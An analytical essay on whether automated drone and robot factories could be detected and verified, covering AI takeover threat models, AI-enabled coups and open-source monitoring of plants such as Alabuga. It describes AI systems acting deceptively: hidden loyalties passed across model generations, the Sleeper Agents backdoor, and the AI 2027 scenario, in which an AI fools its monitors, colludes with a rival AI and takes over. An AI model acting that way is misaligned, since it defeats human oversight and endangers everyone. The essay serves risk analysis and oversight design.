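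Michael Vermeer, lead author of the RAND paper on hijacked robots, reached a similar conclusion when his team studied whether AI could cause human extinction. He explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that an AI system would have to acquire that aim, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep going after its human support had gone. The team concluded that this would be immensely challenging but could not rule it out. Even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. Another method, heating the planet with unusually powerful greenhouse gases, would take a few hundred million tonnes of them. People watching only for robot factories would miss the industrial-scale chemical plants needed to make that much gas.

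All of this makes it harder to kill everyone, but an AI system could rule people without killing them. In an essay from early 2026, Cotra herself finds it plausible that AI systems could take firm control of the world while people still did essential physical work. The systems might then coerce those people into building whatever else was needed. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to Vermeer from the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, argues that an AI system has no reason to hurry once people have lost control.

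Yudkowsky and Soares likewise expect a superintelligence to rely on human industry for as long as it has to. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization* they describe it using existing robots to build better robot factories until it no longer needs people. In this scenario the factories come after the takeover, so finding them would confirm that people had already lost.

Outsiders can still measure how much AI depends on people. Cotra wants researchers to map everything that keeps AI running and count how many people it needs. She thinks the danger changes once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, because a few willing or frightened helpers could be enough to keep it running. She also suggests watching for attempts by AI systems to become more self-sufficient. A new weapons factory might be one such attempt, but so might a private power station or a quiet purchase of chip-making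 equipment.

### Factories that governments want anyway

Governments and companies already want to automate arms production. Anduril, for example, plans to automate the production of submarine parts. Alexander expects investors to compete to build thousands of automated factories for AI systems. Once such plants are common, finding one will be only weak evidence that something is wrong, and most alarms will be false.

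In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra extends this trend to a point at which the whole chain that produces AI, from mines and power stations to chips, would run better without people. She expects that by then machines will be better than people at nearly every physical task, and every country will rely completely on an automated military. AI systems could then easily take over if they tried. Defence ministries would already have bought the weapons, so nobody would have needed to build a secret factory.

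Gradual change of this kind is easy to miss. Two of the tests for a useful warning in *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* are that it comes while people can still respond and that it happens suddenly enough for them to notice. A plant that automates its painting one year and its wiring a few years later would fail the second test. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a related problem in *The Lemoine Effect*. Fiction taught people to take an AI system's claim to be conscious very seriously, but chatbots that imitated human writing made the claim early, and companies and governments got used to ignoring it. Officials who had visited dozens of harmless robotic arms plants might similarly ignore the next one.

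But automated weapons factories are still rare enough that finding one would justify an investigation. Each new plant that a government builds openly will make the next discovery less informative.

Weapons that no customer had ordered would still be suspicious even if automated factories were common. Checking for them would help against a private group or an AI system building weapons in secret, but not against an AI system that waited for a defence ministry to order them, because the contracts and delivery records would be genuine.

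## The view that the danger is deliberate human policy

Another view is that people are more likely than an AI system to order a robotic arsenal, and that it would be dangerous because its owner would need few other people to make or use it. People ordered every real plant described so far. If this view is right, even a plant with genuine documents could be a threat, depending on who signed the documents.

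### How automation could make a coup easier

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the mechanism in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report for Forethought. They start from the fact that even dictators need people to fire the guns, run the ministries and keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, for example, a coup collapsed within three days, partly because officers of elite units would not storm the Russian parliament. Workers in an arms plant can similarly strike or talk to a journalist. Machines that replaced the officers and the workers would not refuse unless somebody had designed them to.

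In one of the three scenarios Davidson and his colleagues describe, a head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him. Armies would normally be cautious about automating, but might rush if a rival country was doing it too.

The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company could tell its AI systems to build a next generation that favoured him while appearing to serve the public. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors until one of them was running military robots, and no other person would need to know. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built a model with a hidden behaviour. It wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told it was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. But responding to a fixed trigger is much simpler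 than serving one person's interests through several generations of AI.

The other route is exclusive access, in which a few executives or officials keep the most capable AI systems for themselves and use them for strategy, propaganda, hacking and weapons design. They could develop new autonomous weapons without employing anyone who might expose them, or hack robots the army already owned. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out, which suggests that they would need thousands of machines, not enough to defeat the whole army. The plant near Munich aims to make that many small drones in a few months, although drones that drop explosives cannot do other things a coup requires, such as arresting ministers or guarding television stations.

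Davidson and his colleagues propose safeguards that would stop any one person from controlling too much. AI companies should make their systems obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and let independent groups test whether the systems do. The companies should also audit their models, training data and code for hidden loyalties, and keep security strong enough to stop their own senior executives from tampering. Several organisations should have access to the best systems. Governments should write these duties into contracts and laws, and avoid putting all AI development into one project unless other risks require it. Armies should buy military AI from more than one supplier, and no single person should direct enough of it to stage a coup.

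A limit on what one person may command would be hard to draft in countries where the constitution makes the president commander-in-chief. Buying weapons from several suppliers is easier, but it only helps if their software differs. If ten drone makers all installed the same AI model, any loyalty hidden in it would be present in all their drones.

Nobody has yet staged a coup of this kind, so the argument relies on history and reasoning. History supports the claim that coups depend on whether troops obey. It is less certain that automation will soon leave so few people able to object. Anduril expects to need thousands of workers in Ohio, and any robot force would also need mechanics, programmers and suppliers.

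### States that no longer need their people

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), under the heading "Power Without People", Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, describes a slower change that could happen without anyone breaking the law. Binder argues that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need has kept governments accountable. Once machines produced the wealth and did the fighting, citizens would lose that leverage, much as horses lost their place in farming and war when engines arrived. Full automation, Binder writes, "could make every state a petrostate". The closest present-day comparison Binder offers is with rulers who live off oil instead of taxes, which lets them ignore their people, as they often do.

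Automation would also change which states are powerful. A country with few people but an automated industrial base could have far more firepower than a populous country without one, and Binder thinks many countries have enough raw materials for this. He calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, so even a short lead would give a country a large advantage.

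Norway is a well-known exception to the comparison with oil. It grew rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because it had strong institutions before it found any. Citizens who no longer paid taxes or served in the army would still have votes and courts. The main disagreement is over whether those would be enough without economic power. Binder does not treat the outcome as settled, and he points out that machines that build drones can also build houses and hospitals.

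He also expects the early years of the boom to draw more people into factories, because investors would compete for workers to build the robots. If so, workers would have unusual bargaining power just before they lost it, and they would have to recognise this while their wages were rising.

Binder doubts that any country could opt out for long, because if China built an automated economy and the United States refused to, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. In their podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in the industrial build-up, and whether such a government could lose the race to develop AI and still win the race to build factories. A democracy that took this risk seriously might feel it had to build the factories first.

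### Why defence ministries want the factories

Defence officials and manufacturers argue openly for mass production, mainly because their rivals are far ahead. Travis Metz, acting director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, says in AviationPros' *US Starts at 'Basically Zero' in Building Cheap Military Drones* that American companies are starting from "basically zero". The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme has about $1.1 billion to buy 250,000 to 300,000 small drones, about as many as Russia plans to make in two weeks. AviationPros also cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese makers could quickly reach 500,000 a month.

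Part of the argument is about attrition. Andy Yakulis, who runs the Utah drone maker Vector Defense, compares his product to a mortar round or a bullet. Armies use up ammunition, so in a long war, how fast factories can replace it matters more than the initial stockpile. Vector makes a few hundred drones a month and is preparing to make thousands.

The deterrence argument is that a large enough force would never have to fight. In an interview with Brest (2026), in *The US Military's $1 Billion Drone Plan to Take on China*, Metz called the number of robots in some future wars "quite dystopian". He wants the United States to be able to use them on such a scale, and so lethally, that it never has to. But he also said that drones go out of date too quickly to sit in warehouses and should go straight to the troops. A stockpile would therefore lose its deterrent value within months or years, and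 deterring a rival would depend mainly on the factories that could replace it.

That gives a government good reason to let its rivals see those factories. The US Army publicly announced its SkyFoundry plan to turn depots and arsenals that once made tank parts and artillery shells into a network of drone factories (Judson 2025, *Army's big drone ambition runs into the hard part*). A year later it was opening depots to the production of drone parts, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Opens Depots To Drone Part Production To Fill Massive Demand*. Greece has been just as open about a state drone factory at Malakasa, north of Athens. Newsbeast's *Το σχέδιο για την εκτόξευση της ελληνικής παραγωγής drones* gives the factory's location and planned opening date, December 2026, and reports that it should raise the capacity of the defence ministry's plants from 5,000 to 15,000 drones a year. Actual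 output will depend on what the armed forces order.

A government that hid a large plant would lose this deterrent effect, so secrecy is a little more suspicious than size. But secrecy is still weak evidence, because governments also hide plants to protect them, as Ukraine does to shield its workshops from Russian missiles.

Armies that are short of soldiers have a further reason to want robots. Ukraine has far fewer people than Russia, and every supply run by a ground robot is one that no soldier has to make. Flying drones save fewer people as long as each one needs a pilot. According to an opinion article in the Jerusalem Post, *Factories can now build drones faster than armies can learn to use them*, training has already fallen behind production, and the advantage will go to forces that can command thousands of machines as one system. An army that cannot find enough pilots therefore has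 a strong argument for autonomous weapons.

The argument about coups also applies to the defence case. If an army needs fewer soldiers to stop an invader, it also needs fewer to overthrow its own government. The officials arguing for mass production are thinking about China and Russia, but the features that suit a drone to a war with either country don't make it safe at home. That would depend on rules about who can command it, such as those Davidson and his colleagues propose.

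### When governments let AI run the build-up

*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, describes governments that authorise a robot build-up while losing control of it. By late 2027, researchers at OpenBrain, an invented American company, have inconclusive evidence that their best AI system, Agent-4, is working against them. A Chinese rival is only two months behind. In the ending that leads to disaster, a committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4. A few quick fixes make the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's interests.

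Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior American officials. In 2028 it persuades the armed forces that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and promises them better ones within months. In Beijing, Chinese AI systems make the same argument about America. Both governments then create special economic zones where an AI system acts as central planner and normal regulations do not apply. Many people who have lost their jobs to AI come for the high pay, and Agent-5 directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Some factories make weapons, including insect-sized drones that poison infantry, but most of the new capacity is used to expand production further. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month.

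In 2029 the two countries agree to end the arms race and replace both AI systems with one they have designed together. The agreement is really a bargain between the AI systems, and the new system does not care about people. It repeatedly asks for and receives permission to expand its factories. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

An inspector could have visited the zones at any time and found valid permits and thousands of willing workers with nothing illegal to report. In the story, people lose their last plausible chance to keep control at the end of 2027, before the zones exist. The useful warning was the evidence about Agent-4, which the committee had already seen.

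Officials in the story mostly fear that a rogue AI system might escape and seek a foreign enemy's protection. They agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres, but nobody plans for an AI system that stays where it is and does its job well.

The plot requires Agent-5 to fool its monitors, win over a government and strike a secret deal with a rival AI system, and failing at any of these could have stopped it. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they avoided assuming that AI could talk anyone into anything. Agent-5 relies on ordinary lobbying, which it does extremely well. The decision to build the weapons is the most believable part, since Metz and his colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Chinese drones without being persuaded by AI.

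Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write the scenario, have since moved their forecasts both later and earlier. By early 2026 Kokotajlo's middle estimate for AI that could fully automate a company's coding was late 2029. The scenario had placed a similar milestone in March 2027. Newspapers reported the delay, and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, complained of substantial errors in the coverage in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his estimate earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

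The largest revision came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of AI replacing those researchers in 2027 at somewhat under half.

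These revisions concern research and office work and give little indication of when robot factories will arrive. The scenario's political forecasts have been less accurate than its technological ones. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority by mid-2026, but in August the AI Futures Project judged that this had not happened. The scenario's arms race depends on rivalry over AI between China and the United States. Without that rivalry, the two countries could still compete over drones, but they would have less reason to hand the planning to an AI system they did not trust.

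### Between ordered and unauthorised

Agent-5's factories were partly rogue and partly deliberate, and real ones could be too. It is therefore more useful to ask how much of the production the people with legal authority over the weapons knew about, and how much of it they approved. The answers fall on a five-step scale.

| Step | What the responsible people know and approve | Example |
|---|---|---|
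| Ordered | They choose the weapons and the quantities | The Greek state factory at Malakasa |
| Delegated | They approve the programme and leave most decisions to an AI system | The special economic zones, as both governments understand them |
| Tolerated | They have reason to distrust the AI system but let it continue | The vote to keep using Agent-4 |
| Concealed | They approve the plant, but a person or an AI system hides part of its output or purpose | An executive's secret loyalties in military robots |
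| Unauthorised | They approve none of it | A factory built by a rogue AI system; no confirmed case |

The scale measures approval, and a later step is not always more dangerous than an earlier one. A president who openly ordered an army of robots loyal only to him would be on the first step, but could be more dangerous than a small unauthorised workshop. The step also affects who can stop production. Whoever ordered a plant can close it, and a government that has delegated the work can close it as long as the AI system obeys. If someone has deceived the government, it may welcome a warning from another country.

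A programme can also be on two steps at once. In *AI 2027*, the generals believe in 2028 that they have delegated the work, while Agent-5 is concealing what the work is for. The factories would look the same in either case, so an outsider would need evidence about decisions inside the programme to tell delegation from concealment.

A ministry may move from ordering to delegating without making a dramatic decision. It could let software schedule production, then choose suppliers, then propose designs, with each change saving time. Mowshowitz, who opposes handing the future to AI systems, writes in *AI #197* that many people now recognise how strong the pressure to do so will be.

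People who plan a coup using AI might lose control of it. A commenter on the online version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for the AI systems to take power themselves. The plotters would have to trust the systems with the whole operation, and could not easily use other people to keep the systems under control. A build-up that an ambitious official had concealed from the government could then become unauthorised even by that official, without any change in the factories or the robots.

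## Can the factories be found?

Analysts have found large drone plants and watched them grow for years. Yet the security services of Russia and Iran failed to find the sites where agents prepared the drones that attacked both countries in June 2025. Size explains much of the difference. A plant that makes thousands of long-range drones a month needs big halls, lorries and a steady supply of engines. Two people in a rented warehouse can assemble enough small drones to attack several air bases. Nobody has yet had to look for an automatic factory, which might produce as much as the large plant with almost as few witnesses as the warehouse.

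### How Alabuga became public

Outsiders heard of Russia's Shahed drone plant in the Alabuga special economic zone, near the town of Yelabuga, before there was much to see. In November 2022 the Washington Post reported that Russia and Iran had secretly agreed to set up a drone plant in Russia, as Seltzer and Caves recount in *Alabuga Drone Plant* (2024). Iran would first send complete drone kits for assembly. Russia would then learn to make the airframes, and later most of the parts.

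Satellite images alone would probably not have revealed the plant's purpose that early. CSIS's *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* (2026) reports that builders had started the two original halls for an earlier project by March 2021, almost a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The exteriors were largely complete by April 2022. Lorries carrying equipment appeared that August, but any manufacturer might have ordered it, and the zone already had about 80 other industrial sites, offices and utilities.

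In June 2023 the White House published a satellite photograph of the site. Two months later the Washington Post and the Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, revealed the contents of internal company documents. *Visible Progress at Russia’s Shahed Drone Production Site* (Albright and Burkhard, 2023) reports that Institute staff spent hundreds of hours on the documents and found detailed production timetables and weak points where foreign governments could apply pressure. That November, The Jerusalem Post reported that the Institute had matched new construction in a September satellite image to a leaked floor plan.

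The documents gave details that no satellite could have shown, including the name of the company responsible, JSC Alabuga, and the fact that one hall was entirely for Shaheds while the other also had different uses. *Alabuga's Shahed 136 Warheads* (2024), from the Institute for Science and International Security, reports that slides from a further leak showed the company wanted far more warheads than Iran had originally agreed to supply, and deadlier ones. The satellite images showed that the company was carrying out its plans, and analysts could keep buying new images after the documents had gone out of date.

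| Date | What the evidence showed | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Russia and Iran had agreed to build a plant | Press report |
| June 2023 | Where the plant was | Satellite photograph from the White House |
| August 2023 | Timetable, floor plans and responsible company | Leaked documents |
| November 2023 | Both halls were in use | Melted snow on the roofs |
| April 2024 | About 4,500 drones supplied, at nearly twice the contracted daily rate | Institute estimate |
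| February 2025 | Two more halls belonged to the plant | Extended security wall in satellite images |
| September 2025 | The site had a store suited to explosives | Earth-covered building in satellite images |
| September 2026 | Part of the production was moving underground | Satellite images of the construction work |

CSIS had counted as many as 116 buildings at 17 facilities in and around the plant by February 2026. Kyiv Post's *Russia Expands Alabuga Drone Factory by 340 Hectares* (2026) reports Radio Liberty's finding that the zone had grown by 340 hectares in the year to May and that builders had started on a separate 450-hectare site nearby. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia moves some Shahed production underground at Alabuga* (2026) gives an estimate of about 42,000 square metres for the underground workshops, slightly more than the area of one of the original halls.

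People outside spy agencies can now do this kind of monitoring. The Intelligence Studies Project's *ISP Tearline Team Reports on Russia’s Construction of Defense Towers* (2026) describes how a team of students at the University of Texas used open sources to study two defence towers near the plant.

Output is much harder to measure than floor space. CSIS cites reports of more than 5,500 drones a month but warns that images alone cannot confirm production rates or which models the plant makes. Ukrainian intelligence told Ukrainska Pravda that Russia plans to make 60,000 long-range drones and 50,000 decoys in 2026. The German newspaper Bild put Alabuga's capacity at up to 11,000 a month. The estimates differ partly because of what they count. The Ukrainian figure averages 5,000 a month without decoys and about 9,200 with them.

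The first press report about the Alabuga factory appeared months before production began. But Alabuga was a favourable case for detection, because two governments were negotiating over money, training and parts, so many people knew about the project, and Western intelligence services had good reason to watch both governments closely. Nobody can count the plants that are still secret, so a list of the plants that were found will make outsiders look better at finding them than they are.

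### What a plant gives away

CSIS inferred the purpose of the buildings at Alabuga largely from how they were connected. Covered walkways hide people and light equipment from above, but their routes showed which halls were used together. Two new halls were built beside the plant in 2024, and the security wall was later extended around them. CSIS treated the extension as clear evidence that drones were being made there.

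Protecting a building can also draw attention to it. Two large buildings had stood next to the plant since 2019, but CSIS had no specific reason to connect them with drones until November 2025, when workers began hanging what looked like anti-drone netting over the roofs. CSIS now thinks it more likely than not that the buildings play a significant part in production. A government at peace could leave out the netting. If it also put its production line inside an existing car-parts factory, the building might look the same as before.

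An automatic factory would not need much of what analysts look at in Alabuga. Two recent housing projects there may eventually have 78 multi-storey buildings in total, and the car parks have grown. Without the housing and car parks, the plant would be a group of plain halls in an industrial zone. Lorries would still come and go, since robots need as many parts delivered as human assemblers do.

In winter, heat can show whether a hall is in use. Albright, Burkhard and Cheng (2023), in *Satellite Imagery Update on Alabuga Shahed-136 Drone Factory*, examined an image from late November in which snow covered every visible roof except those of the two drone halls, which had only a thin layer. They thought it unlikely that anyone had cleared such large roofs by hand, so heat from inside had probably melted the snow. There were also tyre tracks between the halls, and the car park was two-thirds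 full, which also suggested activity. Snow covered the roof of the motor test cells, which suggested that nobody was testing motors at the time.

Good insulation would have hidden the heat, and the method is useless in summer. A warm roof also doesn't show what is underneath it. Robots can work in the cold and the dark, so an automated factory might lose less heat, although some glues and composites need warmth to set.

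The local grid operator can measure a plant's electricity use all year round, but foreign observers rarely see the readings. Assembling small drones probably takes too little power to stand out in an industrial city, though forming metal or making motors takes more. A plant that ran nonstop through the night would have an unusually steady load, but data centres and cold stores do too.

Analysts can find an unknown plant by tracing the sales of a known supplier. Seltzer and Caves used commercial trade data to show that companies in the Alabuga zone had imported aircraft engines, ball bearings, cameras and computing equipment in 2023. Western governments restrict all of these because of their use in Iranian drones. Two Chinese firms had each traded with several companies connected to Alabuga.

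Buyers can disguise such purchases by using front companies or sending goods through a third country. A Russian importer of Taiwanese machine tools, for example, relied increasingly on routes through China and Turkey as sanctions tightened. Customs categories are also broad, and most ball bearings are not used in drones. The largest gap is domestic supply, because a Chinese plant could buy most of what it needed, including the magnets, without anything crossing a border.

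Replacing workers with robots would make a factory's purchases more revealing, because the owner would have to buy the robots and a continuing supply of spare parts, including scarce precision gearboxes. A factory that needs no dormitories for workers might therefore be easier to find through suppliers' order records than in satellite images.

Hiring brought Alabuga a lot of unwanted publicity, despite efforts to disguise the work. Recruiters did not tell applicants that the job might involve making Shaheds, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2024). If drones came up, recruiters talked about a smaller model that another company made in the same building and advertised for civilian use. The project's cover name was motorboat manufacturing.

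The website of the college that supplies many of the workers did not mention combat drones either. But Channel 24's *Главный завод по производству "Шахедов" в России стремительно расширяется* (2026, in Russian) reports that journalists found a hidden page on the same domain that offered work with strike drones and listed the pay. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Rusia își extinde masiv fabrica de drone de la Alabuga* (2026) reports that investigative journalists have identified more than 2,000 employees.

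A fully automatic plant would need only a few technicians, and its job advertisements would resemble those of any other modern factory. Today's robots do not make such a plant possible. Machina Labs, a Californian company that builds metal-forming robots, plans a factory with 50 robotic cells and about 150 workers. Its chief executive, Edward Mehr, says that is nearly as many as factories without robots employ now, according to Aerospace & Defense Technology's *How Machina Labs is Reshaping Defense Manufacturing with AI-Driven 7-Axis Robotics*.

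Test flights are a better clue to a new design than to a new factory. A long-range drone needs open airspace, and problems on its first flights often make more flights necessary. Russia avoided much of this testing by copying an Iranian drone that its forces were already using in the war. Small quadcopters can make their test flights inside a warehouse. Having few workers in the factory makes little difference to how much flight testing a drone needs or where it can be done.

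Leaked documents were the most informative evidence about Alabuga, but nobody can count on getting them. An automated plant would have fewer people to leak them, but it would keep its designs, schedules and orders on computers, where a hacker might copy them all at once. A rogue AI system might not write a production plan that a person would recognise, although any human suppliers would still have invoices.

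### Workshops that nobody found in time

Ukraine's security service, the SBU, prepared its attack of 1 June 2025 partly inside Russia. Kohanets's *Mysterious Ukrainian Couple Behind SBU’s Operation Spiderweb* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation of the preparations. A Ukrainian couple living in Chelyabinsk set up what looked like a logistics firm, rented a warehouse, bought lorries and hired drivers. In about a week they assembled around 150 small drones and eight wooden cabins with roofs that opened by remote control.

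The FSB, Russia's domestic security service, had questioned the couple for three hours when they returned from being vetted in Ukraine. Their premises were a block from the FSB's regional headquarters, according to the Kyiv Independent's *'We went to hell and back to achieve this result'*.

The plan nearly failed on the road. One driver saw the drones when the roof of the cabin he was carrying shifted, and rang his employer in shock. On the SBU chief's instructions, the employer told him the cabins were hunting shelters and the drones were for monitoring wildlife. The driver believed this, repaired the roof and drove on. Another cabin caught fire and exploded, killing the driver.

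The remaining lorries got close enough to launch 117 drones at four air bases. Satellite images later confirmed at least 13 aircraft destroyed or badly damaged, while the SBU claims 41. Russian forces raided the warehouse that evening and found it empty, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian warehouse reportedly storing Ukrainian drones raided by security forces* (2025). Forces News' *Op Spiderweb* reports that the couple had crossed into Kazakhstan four days before the attack.

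Israel did something similar in Iran less than two weeks later. Its intelligence agency, Mossad, reportedly spent months smuggling in parts for hundreds of quadcopters in suitcases, lorries and shipping containers (FDD, *Israel’s Mossad Smuggled Drone Parts Ahead of ‘Operation Rising Lion’*, 2025). Israeli officials also said that some of the drones flew from a secret base near Tehran to attack missile launchers at the start of the assault on 13 June.

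Iranian police announced the discovery of a drone workshop in a house south of Tehran only after the attack had begun. The city's police chief said they had received a report of suspicious people there, according to Report's *Israeli drone assembly facility discovered in Iran's north* (2025). TRT Balkan's *Iranian authorities raid drone workshop run by Israeli 'agents' in Tehran* (2025) shows that they were still raiding alleged workshops a month later. The authorities had just suffered a humiliating failure and wanted to announce successes, so some of the sites may have been less important than the police said.

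Neither operation needed new buildings, a large workforce or much electricity. In both countries, the people most likely to expose the preparations were those who happened to see them, such as the driver in Russia or whoever reported the house near Tehran. If machines had assembled the drones and driven the lorries, there would have been fewer such witnesses.

Russia says it did better the next time. In July 2026 the FSB announced that it had foiled attacks on two air bases and arrested the people responsible. The FSB said balloons and drones had brought containers full of drones into a Russian border region, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Russia's FSB says it foiled Ukrainian attack on air bases*.

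These were small operations, and a war or an occupation would take far more machines. But the Chelyabinsk workshop could in principle be copied. At 150 drones a week, one workshop would make about 7,800 a year, and a hundred would make 780,000 with only about 200 assemblers. A search for large buildings would miss all of them. Supplying them in secret would be much harder, because that many quadcopters would need more than three million motors, delivered to a hundred addresses without making any driver or neighbour suspicious.

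### Factories in shipping containers

The American armed forces are paying for a robotic factory small enough to move. *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (Altman, 2026) reports that Machina Labs has won a $9 million contract to prove that its robots can build airframes for the LUCAS drone at remote locations. LUCAS is a one-way attack drone that American engineers copied from the Shahed, and American forces used it against Iran in 2026.

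The contract runs for 18 months and starts with two sites in the continental United States, according to UA.News' *Machina receives $9 million for containerized production of LUCAS airframes*. The company plans to later adapt the system for use abroad, including in Kuwait.

Each production cell has two robot arms on rails. They shape a metal sheet a little at a time while a frame holds it, so the cell needs no moulds or presses made for a particular part. The cell travels in two standard shipping containers and can start work within days of arriving. Once installed, it measures about 6 by 11 metres and weighs about 54 tonnes.

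Mehr says one cell can make a LUCAS airframe in two to five days, depending on its size. The number of cells needed is the yearly output multiplied by the days per airframe, divided by 365. Rounded up, 1,000 airframes a year would take 6 cells at the faster speed and 14 at the slower one. These would fit into 12 to 28 containers.

This assumes the cells work every day of the year without breaking down. It also covers only the airframes. Engines, electronics and warheads would have to come from elsewhere, and somebody would have to assemble everything.

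Even so, the cells would be very hard to spot. Fourteen of them would take up less than 1,000 square metres, about a fortieth of one original hall at Alabuga, and their 28 containers would attract no attention in a port. The Pentagon wants mobile production so that it can rely less on ordinary supply chains, but the same equipment would also suit someone who wanted to hide a weapons factory.

It would be much less suitable for hiding a plant as large as Alabuga. Making 5,500 airframes a month would take roughly 360 to 900 cells, or 720 to 1,800 containers. Machina is working towards building 30 to 35 cells a year, so even 360 would take about a decade at that rate. Finding out who is buying the cells would be useful to anyone worried about such plants.

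Other equipment could be quicker, at least for smaller drones. Firestorm, another American company, says its mobile 3D-printing factory can produce up to fifty mid-sized airframes a month or thousands of quadcopter frames, according to DroneXL's *3D factories transform drone production* (2025). Machina has so far tested only a half-scale LUCAS, which was unstable in crosswinds, and the company had to move the engine.

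Finding a cell would not reveal its purpose. Mehr says his factories can make car parts in the morning and missile fuel tanks in the afternoon after a software change. Satellite images of the factory and customs records for its robots would look the same whichever it was making.

### Too many alarms

Any system for finding illicit plants will also flag legitimate ones, which are far more numerous. Suppose, for illustration, that a region has 10,000 plants capable of making robotic weapons and that 10 of them are doing so illicitly. Monitors that detect 90 per cent of the illicit plants and wrongly flag 1 per cent of the legitimate ones would produce 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about one alert in twelve would be correct.

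Detecting more of the illicit plants would barely raise the share of alerts that are correct. Finding all 10 would add one correct alert and leave the 100 false ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would leave about 10 false alerts, so nearly half of all alerts would be correct. Nobody knows the real rates for drone plants, because there are too few confirmed secret ones to test a system on.

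Monitors could also check every flagged plant again by a different method. If the second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first check's, about 8 illicit plants and 1 legitimate one would still be flagged. However, monitors would miss two illicit plants instead of one.

In practice, the analysts' mistakes might not be independent. Two analysts studying the same halls and lorries would tend to misread the same things, and an innocent factory with an unusual security wall could mislead both. Purchase records would be a better check on a satellite image than a second analyst, and a visit would be better still if the owner allowed one.

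## Can inspection separate permitted from forbidden production?

Inspectors inside a suspected plant could see things a satellite cannot, but they would still have to decide whether the work there broke a rule. Most parts of a small drone also have civilian uses, so inspectors would need to tell weapons from civilian goods. If the rule banned only autonomous weapons, they would also need to distinguish these from remotely controlled weapons, which can be the same machines running different software. Governments have searched civilian industry for hidden weapons work for a century, with mixed results, but no arms control agreement has yet required anyone to check whether a weapon is autonomous.

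### Why some weapons are easier to limit

An inspector who learns enough to rule out cheating may also learn where to aim a missile or how a company makes its batteries. In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) build a theory of arms control on this trade-off and argue that two properties of a technology largely determine how severe the trade-off is.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the object looks like, whether militaries and civilians develop it the same way, how its owners deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. When distinguishability is low, inspectors need to see more.

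Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The higher it is, the less governments can show inspectors without exposing unrelated secrets. A visit to a nuclear fuel plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but a visit to a drone factory might reveal a lot about the country's other weapons and its commercial secrets.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
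|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Best prospects for agreement, as with long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements with few or restricted inspections, as with warships |
| Military use is hard to recognise | Intrusive inspection of a narrow activity, as with nuclear fuel | "Dead zone", where agreements usually fail, as with cyber weapons |

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies, splitting some into periods to make 29 cases. Five fell in the dead zone: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. Only biotechnology produced an arms control treaty, and that treaty has no verification system.

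Military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for warheads and spacecraft. The Americans wanted inspections to distinguish the two uses, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known open pads. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limits. The rockets had changed for other reasons, but governments that wanted a drone agreement could deliberately create a similar separation, for instance by making military drones only at separate plants.

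Five cases is a small sample, and governments often had other reasons to refuse a deal. Vaynman and Volpe also left production equipment out of their test, because governments gain so little from limiting it that a lack of agreements would prove nothing. They rate industrial manufacturing, in passing, as both widely used and hard to recognise as military, which would put an automatic factory in the dead zone along with the drones it made.

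### Drones and car plants

Until 2006, an armed drone was easy to recognise. The American Predator could circle for hours carrying missiles, and it needed airfields and data links that no hobbyist had. Few civilian drones existed. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict exports of drones that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and relied on their own intelligence to check that others complied.

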